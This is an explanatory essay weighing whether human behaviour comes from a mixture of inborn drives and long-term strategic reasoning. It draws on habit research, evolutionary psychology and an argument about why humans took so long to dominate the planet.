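# Are humans a mixture of instinctive urges and strategic reasoning? The arguments and the evidence

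## What the claim says and what it competes with

Human behaviour seems to come from two sources. One is built-in motivations and automatic reactions, as when people get hungry, flinch at a bang, or reach for a biscuit they had decided not to eat. The other is deliberate reasoning about how to get what they want, sometimes decades ahead, as when someone saves for old age. The mixture view is that each of these controls a substantial part of what people do. Economists and psychologists have found serious reasons to doubt it, some questioning the role of the built-in motivations and reactions and others the role of reasoning.

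In *Willpower, Human and Machine*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander writes that evolution gave him hunger, not the specific behaviour of opening his fridge and eating a slice of Swiss cheese. He worked out that the fridge was the best way to deal with his hunger. He then describes willpower as a competition between a planning module with long-term, abstract goals and various instincts, in which the winner depends partly on which has brought more reward in the past. He adds that he does not know how true this account is.

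The picture goes back at least to Plato's *Phaedrus*, which compares the soul to a charioteer with two winged horses, one obedient and one that he has to drag back by force. David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason cannot move anyone by itself and only finds the means to ends that the passions set. William James argued in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) that humans have more instincts than other animals, and William McDougall's *An Introduction to Social Psychology* (1908) traced all human activity to a list of instincts, each with its own emotion. Critics complained that anyone could invent an instinct for any conduct, and much of the argument moved to habit. *Binary Theorizing Does Not Account for Action Control* (Hommel, 2019) recounts how Narziss Ach had already set will against habit in the laboratory in Germany. He drilled people in answering nonsense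 syllables with rhymes, then told them to rearrange the letters instead. In America, according to *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* (Wood, Mazar and Neal, 2021), Clark Hull and B. F. Skinner treated all action as a product of the environment, and Edward Tolman replied that flexible mental representations motivate it.

Hume's version reveals a problem with the fridge example. If hunger only sets the goal and reasoning finds the means, there may be just one decision process, with hunger among its inputs. The more important cases are those where the urge causes action without going through reasoning, so that a person reaches for the cheese even though they would say, at that very moment, that eating it is a bad idea.

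### The terms

A drive is a built-in motivation, such as hunger or fear, that pushes a person towards a kind of outcome whether or not they judge it useful. An urge is the felt pull of a drive at a given moment. Drives leave the means open, so the same hunger can lead to a fridge or a fishing net. Alexander's other example is his sex drive, which persists even though he knows that contraception stops it from leading to reproduction. One would expect this of an adaptation-executer, an organism that acts on traits that once increased reproduction but does not itself aim to reproduce.

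An instinct is a behaviour or motivation that develops reliably without specific teaching. Psychologists dispute the word, partly because it covers both fixed sequences of movement and broad motives that people can satisfy in many ways.

A Pavlovian response, named after the physiologist Ivan Pavlov, is an automatic reaction, such as approach or freezing, to a cue that predicts something good or bad. It occurs even when it brings no benefit. Dayan and Seymour, in *Values and actions in aversion*, describe these responses as powerful but inflexible, and fixed in advance by evolution. The response has to be innate, but an animal can learn new cues for it. Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues (2023), in *Navigation through the complex world*, give the examples of grooming and nest building, which have built-in triggers (an itch, a hormonal change) but can also be learned as responses to new ones.

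A habit is a learned response that a situation triggers regardless of how much the person currently values its result. Habits are automatic without being innate. A driver brakes at a red light without thinking, but had to learn what the light means. Hunger is innate, but a person may think for hours about how to satisfy it. Evidence that much of daily behaviour is automatic therefore doesn't show that it is instinctive, nor does evidence of inborn motives show that people act on them without deliberating.

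Goal-directed control means choosing an action because of its expected result and the current value of that result. *Hierarchical Action Control* gives the usual two-part test. The experimenter changes the value of the outcome, for instance by letting an animal eat its fill of the reward, and separately changes the causal link between action and outcome, for instance by delivering the reward whether or not the animal acts. An action counts as goal-directed if both changes affect it. The value test alone is not enough because reducing the value of a reward can also weaken Pavlovian approach to it, as *From Actions to Habits* explains. In Pavlovian approach a stimulus predicts the reward, whereas in goal-directed action the animal's own act predicts it.

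Students of learning draw a related line between model-based and model-free choice. A model-based chooser consults a model of what leads to what. A model-free chooser keeps a running score for each action and nudges it after every result. In a simple version,

new score = old score + α × (reward received − old score),

where α sets the speed of learning. Suppose that opening the fridge has a score of 10 and α is 0.1, and that the cheese then goes mouldy, so that each visit now brings nothing. After one disappointing visit the score is 9, after two it is 8.1, and it takes seven visits to fall below 5. A model-based chooser who has heard about the mould does not go at all. Some researchers equate habit with model-free choice. The fit is imperfect, since a model-free score is still a record of rewards, whereas on an older idea, which Hommel also discusses, habits take no account of value.

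Strategic reasoning is goal-directed control over long time horizons. It involves comparing many plans, seeking information, anticipating other people and gathering resources in advance. The two laboratory tests require much less. An animal that stops pressing a lever once the food has lost its appeal has shown goal-directed control, but this is not evidence of strategic reasoning.

These terms allow the mixture view to be stated in a form that could be false. It makes two claims about ordinary adults. The first is that some of their important behaviour, in eating, anger or spending, follows drives and automatic responses even when they know the result is not worth having, and that observers can identify the drive or cue independently of the behaviour it is supposed to explain. The second is that some of their important behaviour comes from strategic reasoning, so it changes when they learn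 a new fact about distant consequences, without retraining or anyone to copy. The first claim fails if apparent urges always turn out to track what the person wants, knows and stands to lose. The second fails if foresight never extends beyond what training or imitation has supplied. There is no agreed threshold for how much behaviour each half must explain, but a fair standard is that leaving out either one should make predictions of everyday conduct clearly worse.

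### Four rivals

The single-planner view is that one planning process controls behaviour and that apparent urges are merely some of its goals, costs or errors. Its boldest statement comes from economics. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed to explain widespread or persistent behaviour as the maximising of stable tastes that differ little between people. Habit, for them, is a way of saving on decisions. They imagine a shopper who buys one unit of a good at a time and can either search for the best price at every purchase or go back to the same seller for a while. If a search costs C, the good costs p, and the price found drifts upwards by a fraction δ with each purchase, the cheapest number of purchases between searches is approximately

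r = √(2C / δp).

With a search cost of 5, a price of 10 and a drift of 1 per cent, r is 10. The shopper skips nine chances to look around and so appears to be acting out of habit, even though a careful planner would do exactly the same.

Stigler and Becker treat addiction similarly. In their model, each use of heroin reduces the user's stock of "euphoric capital", so the same euphoria takes more heroin next time. If demand for euphoria falls only a little as more heroin is needed to produce it, heroin use rises while euphoria declines, even though the user's tastes stay the same. Stigler and Becker grant that their general thesis cannot be proved directly and ask readers to judge it by how much it explains.

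Psychologists also disagree about whether habits and apparent urges are goal-directed. Wood and colleagues retell the story of a professor who heads for the entrance he has used for years, although he knows it is closed for renovation. The standard explanation is that the familiar surroundings triggered the old route. Kruglanski and Szumowska (2020), in *Habitual Behavior Is Goal-Driven*, argue instead that habits do respond to changes in the value of a goal and the chance of reaching it, but more slowly because people pay less attention to routine acts. They argue that a habit that outlives its original goal probably serves another. Köster, Buabang and colleagues (2023), in *A value accumulation account of unhealthy food choices*, describe how goal-directed choice could work for snacks. A person weighs the options on one outcome after another, and taste tends to come before health. If time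 runs out early, the person has considered only taste. The choice then looks like an urge overpowering a goal, although the whole process was goal-directed and stopped too soon.

Wood and colleagues object that nobody can refute the claim that all behaviour serves a goal, because however many goals an experimenter rules out, a defender can suggest another. This is a good objection to the unrestricted claim, but a weaker one when the defender specifies before the test both the goal and the drawbacks of pursuing it. Jan De Houwer and others reply in *Reasons to Remain Critical About the Literature on Habits* that Wood and colleagues dismissed goal-directed explanations too easily. Believers in drives face a similar objection, as McDougall's critics saw, so the mixture view needs independent signs of a drive.

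*Deciding How To Decide* (Boureau, Sokol-Hessner and Daw, 2015) offers a halfway position. It treats self-control as a choice between a default way of deciding that takes little effort and one that takes more. If some higher process always makes that choice well, people are much like Stigler and Becker's shopper, and they should override the default whenever the stakes are high enough. If they sometimes follow the default when they would gladly have put in more thought, that supports the mixture view.

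A different rival view holds that behaviour is nearly all learned habit. The philosopher John Dewey (1922), in *Human Nature and Conduct*, called man "a creature of habit, not of reason nor yet of instinct". He accepted that people have inborn impulses, but thought these were formless until habits organise them. He blamed the persistence of war on the inertia of established habits, whereas conservatives blamed an unalterable human nature. He left impulse one important role, which was to provide a starting point for new habits when old ones clash. Someone who took this view to its limit would predict people's behaviour from what they usually do in a given place, with little regard for what they want.

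Other researchers accept several kinds of control but think two is the wrong number. Mugan and colleagues describe schemes between habit and planning. For example, a traveller to a conference may plan the large steps (fly or drive, which airline) and rely on stored routines for the small ones. Another intermediate scheme, the successor representation, stores forecasts of which situations tend to follow the present one and keeps the values of those situations separately. Unlike a pure habit system or a pure planner, it adjusts quickly if the cheese goes mouldy but has to relearn its forecasts if someone moves the fridge to the garage. *Bad habits–good goals?* likewise places each response on a continuum between habitual and goal-directed control.

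Hommel goes further and rejects the opposition. Almost every action, he argues, is both willed and habitual, because an intention prepares automatic processes that then compete to carry it out. He cites Kurt Lewin's suggestion that a person who means to push a door handle up will not be hindered by having pushed thousands of handles down, but may push it down by mistake if opening the door is only a step toward getting a glass of water. There is a similar dispute in the psychology of reasoning, where Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Mythical Number Two*, criticize the division of mental processes into two types and *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* defends a version of it. The mixture view can allow for more than two mechanisms, but it has a problem if their properties do not sort into an urge-like group and a planning group. They do not sort neatly, since Pavlovian approach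 is innate in form and can weaken when the reward loses value, while a habit is learned and does not weaken in this way.

On the last competing view, people do have instinctive urges, but what looks like foresight may be mostly socially learned routine. A school-leaver who compares universities seems to be optimising a career, but may be doing what people of that age and class do. Ordering a cake a week before a party is hard to learn from reward, because the cake arrives so long after the order, but easy to learn by copying. If communities keep the routines that happen to work, their members will look like planners even if nobody plans much. A difficulty for this view is that somebody had to do each thing first, though lucky accidents and selective copying might explain much of this. It is also hard to distinguish a person who combines copied routines to solve a new problem from a person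 who plans. The view is easiest to test in situations for which a culture has no routine, where foresight should collapse if the view is right.

### Where the predictions part

These views make different predictions when an outcome loses its value, as in the tests above, when a cue conflicts with reward, or when a hormone changes while the person's information about the world stays the same. *Action versus valence in decision making* (Guitart-Masip, Duzel and colleagues, 2014) describes a Pavlovian coupling between action and the prospect of good or bad outcomes. An experimenter can create a conflict between cue and reward with a game in which players must hold still to win, even though the promised reward pulls them to act.

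Finally, present bias means giving extra weight to what happens now, which can lead people to reverse a plan when the time comes to carry it out. The assumption of stable tastes rules this out, and Stigler and Becker say in a footnote that, applied consistently, it rules out any preference for earlier over later. Even a planner who discounted the future by the same percentage each day would not reverse a plan merely because its date had arrived, because a day's delay would always reduce a reward's value by the same proportion.

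| View | An outcome loses its value | A cue conflicts with reward | A hormone changes | A plan comes due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | Well-practised acts persist for a while; considered ones stop | Errors lean towards the built-in reaction, even in people who know the rule | Motivation shifts without new information, and some reactions with it | People often reverse it when temptation is near, and some guard against that beforehand |
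| Single planner | Acts stop once the person notices, sooner at high stakes | Errors fade once the person knows the rule and wants the prize | A goal gains or loses weight; the means stay flexible | People keep it unless facts or costs have changed |
| Learned habit | Practised acts persist until retraining | Errors follow past training, in either direction | Little changes, unless the bodily state is itself a cue | The usual behaviour beats the plan |
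| Many systems | Some systems adjust to a new value but not to a new route | The result depends on which system is in control | One system shifts while others stay put | The result varies with the systems involved |
| Socially learned routine | Acts persist while custom supports them | Errors have no fixed direction across cultures | Feelings may shift; conduct follows custom | People keep the plans that custom supports |

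Some of the table's predictions are firmer than others. The many-systems view predicts little until its holders say which systems they mean. In the hormone column, the mixture and single-planner views are similar, since both allow a hormone to make someone hungrier. They differ only over whether fixed reactions come with the hunger. The value test cannot decide between the mixture view and the habit view if the experimenter uses only heavily practised acts, because both predict that those acts will persist. The two views make different predictions about what a person will do in a situation that neither practice nor custom has prepared them for.

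## Why evolution would build drives rather than a single planner

If people can work out what to eat and why, they do not obviously need hunger as well. A planner whose only aim was to leave descendants would eat to stay alive long enough to have children, and would give up sweets once they did more harm than good. Evolutionary theory offers an explanation of why humans have drives such as hunger instead of planning everything around that one aim.

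An inherited trait spreads if it led those who had it, or relatives who shared it, to leave more offspring than others did. Inclusive fitness is the measure that counts both routes. Tooby and Cosmides (1990) emphasise in *The Past Explains the Present* that natural selection has no foresight. An animal gets its genes at conception, before it meets the conditions it will live in, so its inherited design can reflect only what worked for its ancestors.

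Our ancestors had to eat and mate long before any of them could reason about reproduction. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an essay on the website If Anyone Builds It, uses squirrels as an example. To store nuts as part of a plan to pass on its genes, a squirrel would need to understand winter, eating, mating and the links between them. Squirrels with a slight compulsion to hide nuts survived more winters without understanding any of this. The resulting behaviour is crude, and the essay reports that squirrels fail to recover more than 70 per cent of the nuts they hide, and that beavers plug holes at the sound of running water but ignore visible leaks that experimenters have silenced.

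Genes can also link a taste to a reward more easily than they can make an animal care about nutrition, let alone inclusive fitness. Linking a taste to a reward takes a sensor and a connection to existing reward circuits, while caring about inclusive fitness takes a concept that biologists worked out only in the twentieth century. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that the reproductive benefit of food can also come months after the meal. Sugar eaten in autumn becomes fat, which helps an animal survive the winter, mate in spring and have young in summer. An animal that learns by trial and error could hardly connect the sugar with the young, but it can easily learn to look for more apples if apples taste good.

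Quintin Pope, commenting on Nate Soares's *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), argues that genes can shape the brain's reward circuits and how it learns, but not the values a person forms during life. Since no ancestor had the concept of inclusive fitness, selection could not have favoured circuits that made people value it. Another commenter, James Payor, objects that ancestral humans had some sense of having many descendants or a powerful family. Pope accepts that they had related concepts, so some people may want a dynasty, which is close to wanting fitness but not the same.

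On Yudkowsky's account, the ability to reason about consequences in general evolved last, and human ancestors used it to pursue what they already found rewarding. A human engineer might have replaced those rewards with a list of facts, such as that fatty food usually helps reproduction, and let the planner work out what to do. Natural selection cannot redesign a brain all at once. Yudkowsky thinks that a planner whose only goal is fitness is possible in principle, whereas Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, suspect that no computing system could have that goal. The argument holds in either case, because it only requires that such a planner was much harder to reach by small, useful steps than a set of drives.

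This last step is a reconstruction that nobody can observe, and it doesn't explain why the older mechanisms would have kept some direct control over action, as the mixture view also requires. Alexander suggests a reason in *Willpower, Human and Machine*, while discussing artificial minds and comparing them with human ones. A planner added to existing instincts will at first do worse than them at most things, so the mind should begin by relying mainly on the instincts and shift towards the planner as the planner improves. This makes a mixture plausible, but it doesn't establish how far the shift has gone in humans.

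### Executing adaptations or maximizing fitness

Tooby and Cosmides argue that organisms are adaptation-executers, not fitness-maximizers. Selection built the mechanisms that people inherit, and those mechanisms, together with present circumstances, cause what people do. If a woman salts her eggs, Tooby and Cosmides would ask what inherited preference for salt she has, if any, and how it suited the body's needs and the supply of salt in the Pleistocene. They would not ask how the salt increases her fitness. They allow that some inherited mechanisms pursue goals, such as staying warm or protecting an infant, but deny that any mechanism has fitness itself as its goal.

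Other evolutionary researchers disagreed. Tooby and Cosmides quote Robin Dunbar, who suggested that varied social systems could all express one deep rule, such as rearing as many offspring as possible. They also quote Austin Hughes, who thought past advantages were a weak explanation for present behaviour. Tooby and Cosmides reply that when behaviour does promote fitness today, it does so because today's conditions still resemble ancestral ones. Where conditions have changed, people should adjust if they follow a general rule of maximizing offspring, but may act in ways that badly harm their fitness if they execute old adaptations.

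Symons (1990) describes one such case in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*. The Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, had recently acquired tobacco and cannabis. About half the men and a third of the women smoked, which devastated their health. The anthropologist Robert Bailey had known Efe to walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours and walk back the same day to earn enough to smoke for twelve hours. Heavy smokers passed up chances to earn food and goods, and poorer men were less likely to obtain wives. Symons does not find this puzzling, because there is no reason to expect a new drug to help anyone reproduce, but someone who believes that people maximize fitness has to look for a hidden benefit.

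### Sugar, condoms and sperm banks

Yudkowsky builds on the same distinction in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, using sweet taste as his main example. Fifty thousand years ago, sugar and fat were scarce and important, and people who liked them had more surviving children. Taste buds are connected to circuits that make a person want more of what they have just eaten, and they still work this way now that food is plentiful. In Yudkowsky's modern example, a person wants chocolate, plans how to get it, eats it, gains weight, gets fewer dates and has fewer children, which is the opposite of the effect that caused the taste to evolve.

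He goes too far in claiming that nobody who deliberately maximized fitness would eat a cookie unless they were starving. One cookie makes almost no difference to anyone's fertility, and he gives no evidence for the later links in the chain. But people clearly like sweetness for its own sake, and many buy sweeteners that contain no calories.

Contraception, Alexander's example of a drive that no longer leads to reproduction, is weaker evidence than it seems. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Kaj Sotala points out that people have always had ways to limit their families. He cites reports that the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, disposed of about a fifth of their children, and that among the Ayoreo of Bolivia 54 of 141 births recorded during one period of fieldwork ended in infanticide. Foragers have to carry young children from camp to camp, so parents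 who raise fewer may keep more of them alive. A couple who limit births could therefore be maximizing fitness in some conditions. Sotala also argues that sex was never enough to produce surviving children, because parents had to want to keep them alive.

Sperm donation is a cleaner test of whether people try to maximize their genetic fitness, because another family raises the child. Alexander says he wants children because he likes them and feels some vague moral obligations, but he doesn't want to donate to hundreds of sperm banks to spread his genes as widely as possible. Banks reject many applicants, but men who were maximizing their fitness would still compete for places. In the comments on Soares's essay, Ben Pace says women could do something similar by having their eggs removed and paying others to carry the children. He suspects that many women could have 50 to 100 children this way.

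Shoshannah Tekofsky replies in the same discussion that a woman who tried this might face legal penalties and public hostility, and that her children might suffer too. She also knows people, most of them women, who base all their major decisions on the number and quality of their offspring. Rob Bensinger suggests testing whether such parents are maximizing fitness by asking whether they would be strongly tempted to make their children poorer or less happy if that would lead to more grandchildren. Tekofsky accepts that these parents are a small minority. She later marked her essay on the subject, *Deprecated: Some humans are fitness maximizers*, as out of date because she had become unsure what counts as a maximizer.

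Soares relies on thought experiments. He asks whether readers would let someone replace their enjoyment of beautiful scenery with mechanical reasoning that served their fitness better, if another adjustment kept them equally attractive to mates. He would refuse. He also doubts that parents would stop loving children who no longer had genomes. These questions help distinguish loving a child from valuing its genes, but people's answers are weaker evidence than how men actually treat sperm banks.

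The examples are good evidence that people do not aim at reproduction as such, but much weaker evidence that people plan badly. A perfect planner who wanted sex, chocolate and two children would use condoms, buy chocolate and ignore sperm banks. Inventing the condom required understanding how sex leads to pregnancy and finding a way to have sex without it. The Efe smokers' long walks also took planning, though for something that harmed them. Stigler and Becker could accept all of these cases, since their theory does not require people to want descendants.

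The examples therefore support built-in goals more than weak planning, but they don't establish that the goals are inborn, since someone might have learned to love chocolate from childhood treats. To show that a drive is inborn, researchers need more direct evidence, such as the measured effects of appetite hormones. They also need cases of people acting against their own judgement, like the person reaching for the cheese, to show that drives sometimes bypass planning. Yudkowsky, by contrast, responds to chocolate as a planner with two conflicting goals would. He enjoys the taste, wishes that chocolate were less harmful, and would be happy to redesign either the chocolate or his own biochemistry.

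### Objections

Some people think the contrast between drives and fitness is exaggerated, because human drives have been so good at getting people to reproduce. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, an essay from a debate about AI, uses "alignment" to mean the match between what a process selects for and what its products do. It estimates that humans are more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical species of great ape, measured by something like the number of copies of their genes. The essay argues that humans would have died out if intelligence had turned them away from reproduction, and that some people, such as nobles preoccupied with their bloodlines, do seem to pursue fitness consciously.

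Commenters reply that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the total. One of them imagines a gene that helps its carriers slightly but makes every member of the species reproduce slightly less for each copy in the population. To put numbers on this, let p be the share of the population that carries the gene, and suppose that

offspring of a non-carrier = 1 − 0.2p,
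offspring of a carrier = 1.05 − 0.2p.

Carriers always do better than non-carriers, so the gene spreads. When nearly everyone has it, each individual leaves only about 0.85 offspring and the population shrinks. A gene with the opposite effects would disappear even though it helped the species grow. The essay's defender answers that a gene this harmful can destroy the group that carries it, so competition between groups works against such genes. The commenter agrees that this happens but maintains that most selection is between genes within a species.

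The commenter is probably right about how selection built the brain, and the size of the human population does show that planning has not yet made people's drives work against reproduction on a disastrous scale. But we cannot tell from population size what people aim at. People who wanted sex, food and the safety of their children, and planned well enough to get them, could fill the world without caring how many copies of their genes existed. Symons gives another reason not to infer how a mind is designed from how many offspring its owner has. Even if fever helps to fight infection, the individuals with the highest fevers may have the fewest offspring, because they were the sickest. Human numbers also grew mostly in recent millennia, which raises a separate question about how strategic earlier people were.

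Sotala's main objection is that fitness was never a goal anyone was supposed to have. He imagines a breeder who wants light-coloured moths, in a population where 60 per cent of the copies of a colour gene are the light version and the rest are dark. The breeder keeps all the moths with two light copies, three quarters of those with one of each and half of those with two dark copies. If each moth he keeps contributes 100 copies to the next generation, each light copy leaves 45 copies on average and each dark one 32.5, so the light version rises to 67.5 per cent. Those averages are the fitness of the two versions. They measure how strongly the breeder favoured lightness, but he wanted light moths. Sotala argues that humans were likewise selected for many particular desires, including desires for sex and for children, and that they still act on them.

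A commenter on Sotala's essay replies that the comparison fails in nature. Birds ate whichever moths stood out, so light moths did well on clean trees and dark ones on sooty trees. Survival and reproduction explain why the favoured colour changed, whereas colour alone does not. The reply is fair, but it does not show that the moths or anyone else had fitness as a goal. Tooby and Cosmides had already warned against treating evolution's "goal" as the organism's own. Sotala's essay is therefore a good objection to the idea that people have betrayed a purpose evolution gave them. It does not weaken the argument for drives, since he too concludes that people have many inherited desires, and that culture and circumstances affect how much each one counts.

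A more general objection is that people can invent an evolutionary story for any trait. The adaptation-executer view seems especially open to this, because its defenders can attribute useful behaviour to an adaptation and harmful behaviour to a changed environment. Symons answers that a claim about an adaptation is a claim about design and the past environment, both of which researchers can test. They can compare species that faced similar or different problems, and check whether the trait solves its supposed problem precisely, economically and reliably, as the lens of the eye does in focusing light. A theory is easier to test if it specifies the exact cue people respond to rather than only a benefit.

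One of Symons's own examples shows how hard this can be. He reports Margie Profet's theory that sickness in early pregnancy protects the embryo by making women avoid foods that smell or taste of toxins. Pregnancy sickness is reportedly absent in a few cultures, nearly all of which live on maize, so Symons suggests that a shortage of the vitamin niacin may prevent it from developing. He may be right, or he may be explaining away cases that don't fit the theory. Researchers could test his suggestion by checking whether pregnancy sickness appears in these populations when women have enough niacin. Claims about hunger, fear and lust need the same kind of testing. Evolutionary theory makes it likely that people have some inborn drives, but establishing any particular one also takes evidence from bodies and behaviour.

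## The argument that fully strategic humans would have taken over the world earlier

Humans now dominate the planet, but for most of their history they lived as small groups of foragers. If they had always pursued long-term goals as well as a perfect planner would, one might expect them to have gained power over the world much sooner. The argument runs as follows:

1. Power and resources help with nearly any long-term goal.
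2. Fully strategic people would see this and act on it.
3. Anatomically modern humans existed for very roughly 300,000 years before they dominated the planet.
4. So they were not fully strategic.

People with different goals can need the same things. Someone who wants to build temples and someone who wants to feed forty grandchildren would both benefit from more land, food and allies. A supporter of the mixture view would add that urges delayed humans' takeover of the world, because people who could have planned far ahead spent their time on hunger, fear, lust and quarrels instead.

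It is uncertain when *Homo sapiens* first appeared and when it took over the world. Gowdy (2021) dates the species to about 300,000 years ago, and an article in Scientific American (2015) to about 200,000. According to the magazine article, humans left Africa with advanced projectile weapons, "ready to bend the whole world to their will", long before anyone farmed. Other people might date human dominance from the first cities or the steam engine. But even on the article's account, people who looked like us stayed in Africa for tens of thousands of years first, so any of these dates leaves a long delay to explain.

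### Whether people could have multiplied faster

One possible explanation is that humans simply breed too slowly to have filled the world any earlier. A population that starts at N₀ and grows by a fraction g each year reaches N after

t = ln(N / N₀) / ln(1 + g) years.

A population of 10,000 that grows by 1 per cent a year reaches 8 billion in about 1,370 years. With 25 years between generations, that growth requires each couple to have about 2.6 children who survive and become parents themselves. At a tenth of that growth rate, it takes about 13,600 years, still a small part of the 300,000 years that humans have existed. If there were 10,000 people at the start, their numbers actually grew by less than 0.005 per cent a year on average, doubling about once every 15,000 years.

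Breeding speed therefore did not limit population growth, but people who wanted faster growth may still have lacked the food to sustain it. Robson (2001) cites Thomas Malthus's argument that population tends to grow faster than output. Suppose our 10,000 people live in a region that can feed 20,000. At 1 per cent a year, they fill it in 70 years. If they then learn to get ten times as much food from the same land, they fill it again in about 230 years. Whenever the region is full, deaths keep pace with births, however strategic the parents are. The slow growth of the human population may mostly reflect how slowly people found new land and better ways to feed themselves.

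A defender of the argument can reasonably answer that a strategic person would have worked on getting more food, but wanting more food doesn't mean knowing how to get it. People who have never seen a field of wheat can't compare farming with foraging. They can experiment, but that uses up time and food, and the largest benefits may arrive long after the experimenter has died. Suppose a planner gives each generation half as much weight as the one before. A benefit 40 generations (about 1,000 years) away then gets less than a trillionth of the weight of the same benefit today. Such a planner could be perfectly consistent and very good at getting what they want, and still do nothing to bring about a civilization in the distant future. The argument therefore requires people who both plan effectively and care about the distant future.

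Whether strategic foragers could have produced much more food much sooner depends on the climate, how many people there were to have ideas, and how well each generation preserved what the last one had learned.

### A species, a ruler or a family line

"Humans would have taken over" could mean that the species would have done so, that some individual would have, or that some family would have filled the world with its descendants. Each claim would show something different about how people think.

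If the claim is about the species, it treats humanity as a single agent. The delay would show that humanity as a whole did not plan well, but a group of good planners may not act like one good planner. Suppose twenty bands share a valley, and any one of them could breed a better grain by using 10 units of food. Neighbours copy whatever works, so the grain would be worth 2 units to each band, or 40 in total. But the band that bred it would use 10 units to get 2, so if every band is strategic, each may wait for another to do the work, and the valley may never get the grain.

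Conflicting aims do not fully explain the delay, because strategic people would look for ways around the problem, such as sharing the burden. Scott Alexander points out in *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) that every human wants something slightly different from every other, yet people cooperate in an economy and mostly don't plot to kill each other. The twenty bands could also cooperate if they had a way to make agreements and punish anyone who broke them. Such institutions may have taken a long time to develop, even among people who would have gained from them.

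A species can also come to dominate without a species-wide strategy. Farmers transformed the planet through their combined efforts to feed themselves, though no early farmer planned for humans to control most of the world's good land. So the timing of the takeover, whether early or late, does not prove whether people were strategic.

A person's failure to seize power over everyone else is not evidence that they plan badly, because only one person can rule the world. If a million equally capable people try, nearly all of them will fail, however well they plan. In a fair contest each has a one in a million chance, so trying makes sense only if they would gain more than a million times as much from ruling the world as they would lose by trying. Many people would sensibly decide not to try, especially if the losers tend to get killed.

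Some people may not want to rule at all. Gowdy writes that societies before agriculture were egalitarian and that hierarchy became normal only with farming and states, and he concludes that humans are not greedy and exploitative by nature. If so, ancient people may have planned well for the lives they wanted, which did not include ruling anyone. Power can help someone reach a goal and still not be worth the trouble of getting it. Someone who wants to live quietly by a lake with their family would like more fish and fewer enemies, but conquering the next valley could easily make them enough new enemies to leave them worse off.

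Another possible explanation for equality among foragers is that some people wanted to dominate and the others stopped them. A would-be chief with no stored grain or paid guards has little power over companions who can gang up on him or leave. If so, the companions who resisted were being quite strategic. We can't tell which explanation is right from the fact that these societies were equal.

The essay *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* argues that human brains reliably learn what counts as high status, although the markers differ between cultures, and that evolution connected this idea to people's motivation and planning. If that is true, many people have always wanted something close to power. But status is relative, so one person usually gains it at another's expense. A hunter can become the most admired man in a camp of thirty without the camp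 gaining any land or new tools. People could therefore compete skillfully for status for thousands of generations without humanity as a whole becoming more powerful.

Alexander has a better example of individuals failing to be strategic. He imagines an American whose driving purpose is to make the Soviet Union more powerful than the United States. Making speeches in the town square would only get him shunned, and a homemade bomb would get him jailed for life. The intelligent plan is to behave like a perfect patriot, spend years getting into the CIA or the Air Force, and wait for a chance to pass on secrets. Most American communists did nothing like this. Alexander thinks this is because people who support a foreign power mostly want to do normal things like eat and raise families, most are bad liars, and few could bear to betray their friends repeatedly for years. He adds that a plan starting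 with five years of doing things you hate will probably never happen.

These reasons do not all support the mixture view. A man who cares a little about communism and a great deal about his children is being strategic when he stays at home with them, and someone who lies badly lacks a skill. The only case that supports the mixture view is the communist who thinks, all things considered, that he should join the CIA but cannot make himself do it because the daily work is so unpleasant. Alexander doesn't say how many people are like this, and he offers no data. But his example suggests a better test than world domination, since researchers can ask living people what they want and then watch whether they take even the easy and obvious steps towards it.

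The limit on food matters much less for the claim about family lines. Suppose that two people in a stable population of 10,000 pass on to their descendants both a wish for as many descendants as possible and the skill to get them, and that the ratio of their line to everyone else grows by 1 per cent a year. If the two groups did not intermarry, their line would make up half the population after about 860 years. It would grow by replacing other people, so it would not need new land or better food.

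The fact that people do not behave like members of such a family is therefore somewhat telling. Behavioral Scientist's *Rationalizing the “Irrational”* observes that few people spend their time plotting to maximize their reproductive output. But like most men's lack of interest in sperm banks, this is evidence about what people want, not how well they plan. The calculation also assumes that each generation would inherit the wish, keep the skill, and stay ahead of neighbours who could copy its methods or fight back, and a family could fail at any of these.

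### The stupidest species that could have done it

Several writers have used the late arrival of civilization to draw conclusions about human minds, mainly about intelligence rather than urges. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He thinks humans started one because they got there first, not because they were especially well adapted to it. The essay *Why Motivated Reasoning?* gives the reasoning: if a less intelligent mind had been enough, our less intelligent ancestors would have started one sooner.

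This argument relies on civilization developing much faster than intelligence evolves. Suppose, for illustration, that starting a civilization takes 100 points of intelligence, that evolution adds one point every 10,000 years, and that a species with 100 points needs 10,000 years to get from its first farms to its first computers. By the time it has computers, it has only 101 points. Evolution has had too little time to raise its intelligence far above the minimum, so the people who built the computers are barely intelligent enough to do it.

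If Bostrom is right, low ability could explain the whole delay without any appeal to urges. A beginner at chess may badly want to win and still lose because they fail to see what their opponent will do next. Similarly, a person with no distracting urges who could compare only two plans at a time, or look only a few days ahead, would be very slow to take over the world. The takeover argument is about people who were not *fully* strategic, which includes both those who could not work out a good long-term plan and those who worked one out but gave in to an urge instead of following it.

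*Why Motivated Reasoning?* suggests a link between the late takeoff and something like urges. Its author describes playing the computer game Civilization at ten in the evening, knowing that it is time for bed, and thinking that this turn is not a natural stopping point, or that half an hour won't matter. He suggests that the brain has two systems for evaluating plans, an old one that is short-sighted and emotional, and another that considers the long term and what other people will think. On this account, general long-range planning is new in the human line, so evolution has not had time to make the two systems work well together. The short-sighted system still looks for outputs that will soon feel good, and it now finds excuses that the long-range system accepts.

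This is close to the mixture view, and it fits the familiar experience of arguing oneself into one more turn. But the late takeoff only gives a reason to expect human minds to have faults. The essay adds that the human brain has evolved too quickly to have settled into its best form, and neither point shows which faults to expect. The author bases the two systems on what it feels like to make excuses, and he warns that his model may be wrong even if his criticism of other theories is correct.

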